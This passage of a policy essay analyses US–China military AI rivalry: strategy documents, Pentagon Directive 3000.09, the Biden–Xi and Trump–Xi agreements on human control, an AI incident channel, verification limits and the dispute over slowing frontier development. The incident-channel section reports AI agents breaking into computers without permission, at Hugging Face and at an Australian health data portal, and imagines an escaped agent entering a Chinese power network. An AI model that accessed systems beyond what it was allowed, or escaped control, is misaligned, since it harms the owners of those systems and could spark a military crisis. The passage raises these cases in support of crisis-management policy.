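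Governments also learn about each other from published strategies. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, reviewed a decade of American strategy documents in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI's growing role in US military strategy. They quote the 2017 National Security Strategy on the need for overwhelming superiority and the 2018 defence strategy on the erosion of the American edge. They conclude that the United States is turning to AI to preserve its global dominance, and that other countries will respond by competing harder.

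Liu and Li warn of a security dilemma in which great powers assume the worst of one another, but their own reading of the American documents makes the Pentagon look formidable. They cite a claim by then defence secretary Lloyd Austin that it had more than 600 AI projects in 2021, and they write that precision strikes let the United States reach its aims with almost no civilian deaths. Neither claim shows how many of those projects reached trained units. American officials write strategies partly to win money from Congress and to hurry their own bureaucracy, and a foreign reader can easily mistake the ambition for an achievement, as Americans can when they read PLA purchase requests.

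They advise Beijing to talk to Washington to avoid an arms race, while also speeding up China's AI industry and preparing for the talks to fail. They cite a 2023 CNAS report that similarly advised the American government to restrict China's AI development and explore ways to manage crises with Beijing. Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but when both governments follow such advice, each government's preparations give the other a reason to doubt its diplomacy.

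Many organisations also gain from the race. Liu and Li describe a "military-industrial-science complex" of American companies, universities and defence agencies. China has one too, which includes the 1,560 organisations that won PLA contracts for AI in 2023 and 2024. Armed services on both sides can cite the rival's progress when they ask for larger budgets, and AI companies can cite it when they argue against regulation. Few of these organisations have a financial reason to say the threat is smaller than it looks, though that doesn't make the threat false.

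### Dropping out and setting limits

The slogan that a country cannot afford to lose is an argument against giving up military AI, which nobody in either government proposes. Officials also use it against much smaller steps. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

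The Cold War shows that rivals can limit particular dangers and still compete. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their ships and aircraft at sea. Both went on building missiles and submarines for years.

A government can judge each proposed limit by how much military value it would give up and how badly it would suffer if its rival cheated. A ban on all AI in targeting would give up too much and do too much harm if the rival cheated. A rule that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons would sacrifice almost nothing, because no leader wants to lose that decision to a machine.

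### Limits that governments have tried

The main American limit is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Qi, certain weapons also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The United States can also change it on its own, so Chinese planners can't rely on it.

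China has put more of its effort into the United Nations. Its position papers, as Qi summarizes them, call for prudence, human control and broadly accepted rules on military AI. But at UN talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats defined the fully autonomous weapons that concerned them very narrowly, partly by requiring that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would leave most autonomous weapons legal. The United States has promoted its own political declaration on responsible military AI, which China has not joined.

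In Peru in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made the most important bilateral statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In the White House's narrower summary at the time, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, AI could still sort the radar and satellite data a president would use to judge whether an attack is under way. Qi writes more generally that AI is spreading through many parts of the systems around leaders, so keeping the final decision with a person doesn't solve the problem.

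Support for the documents produced by international summits on responsible military AI has declined. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not support the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast.

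### From Switzerland to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States was asking for cooperation on AI safety while trying to deny China the chips needed to build AI.

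The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when officials in both capitals became alarmed by what a model like Anthropic's Mythos could do to banks, hospitals and government networks. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses "AI".

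In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. One likely trigger for a report is an AI agent that gets into computers without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

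Suppose a similar agent got into a Chinese power company's network during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack. Qi argues that the channel should help answer that question and leave blame for later. He suggests a short form giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident each side is about the source, any signs of faked evidence and the steps taken to contain it. A government might lie on the form or refuse to reveal what it knows about its own networks. But a prompt American warning that an agent had escaped would still give Beijing an explanation other than war.

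Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

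China's official account does not mention any agreement on military operations. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint statement promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

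The agreement would change little, even as Bessent describes it. People launched the American campaign against Iran, though Maven helped pick its targets. A commander could likewise order a major attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, and a human would still have been "involved". To limit autonomous weapons, the two governments would have to specify which decisions a person must make and how much time that person needs to make them.

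### Why software is hard to verify

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its drones need an operator's permission before attacking. Two drones that look identical may follow different rules, and a technician can load new software minutes after an inspector leaves. Inspectors could demand to see the code, but it would show them how to deceive or disable the weapon, so no military would readily agree.

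Even with full access, inspectors could not be sure how a weapon would behave in war. Engineers cannot reliably predict everything a large neural network will do from its parameters, and testers cannot try every situation it might face. An inspector could watch a drone request permission in a hundred trials and still not know what it would do when an enemy jammed its radio.

Inspectors might instead check records. A military could log who approved each attack and give its rival a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an accident, the military could release the log, and the rival could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since. This would make it harder to invent an excuse, but it would not prove that the original entries were true or that every weapon had a log.

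Large training runs are easier to monitor than weapons because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Two countries could agree on a maximum size for these runs and inspect the biggest data centres. But better methods keep reducing the compute that a model needs. At the recent rate, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train this year might take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after, so a fixed limit would soon miss the models it was meant to cover. Companies also use many of the same chips to run models for customers, and an inspector outside a busy data centre cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or running one.

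China would have another reason to object, because verifying such a limit would require it to reveal how many advanced chips it has and where they are, which is just what American officials need to know to enforce export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

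Governments can most quickly adopt limits that need little checking. A country benefits from keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons even if its rival does not do the same. Both countries also benefit from warning each other about a runaway AI agent before either mistakes its actions for an attack. Limits on weapons that would significantly help win a war are worth more, but a government would need much better evidence before trusting its rival to keep them.

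### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Four days before the essay appeared, Bessent had made the usual objection that China would not pause. In November he added that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

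Bessent's reply is strongest against a long pause by American companies alone. If they lead by six to eight months, a six-month halt would use up most or all of that lead. A month of extra testing would shorten it by at most a month, and probably by less where Chinese companies depend on copying American models. A pause of several years would be risky because Chinese companies also do original research and could overtake American companies.

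The Pentagon could also install the models it already has during a pause in training. Its security approvals are slow, so existing models still offer plenty of unused military benefit. A pause would still have a military downside, because the Pentagon could speed up approvals without one. But slower progress in frontier models need not produce a weaker military, especially if officials treat adoption as urgently as they now treat the race.

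The leading companies also have an interest in a slowdown. One that applied to everyone would leave them in front, and if they agreed among themselves on the pace of progress, they could also limit competition. Their self-interest does not make Amodei's warning wrong, but it is a reason for governments to set the terms and for outsiders to check them.

If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to fall further behind, but they would still have to agree on where to stop. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after an international authority had taken control of the technology. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

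The same difficulty exists in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes agreement harder. A freeze at today's levels would keep China in second place. If the gap in models keeps narrowing, as Kimi K3 suggests it may, Beijing will have less reason to refuse a freeze, but Washington will have less of a lead to protect it if China cheats.
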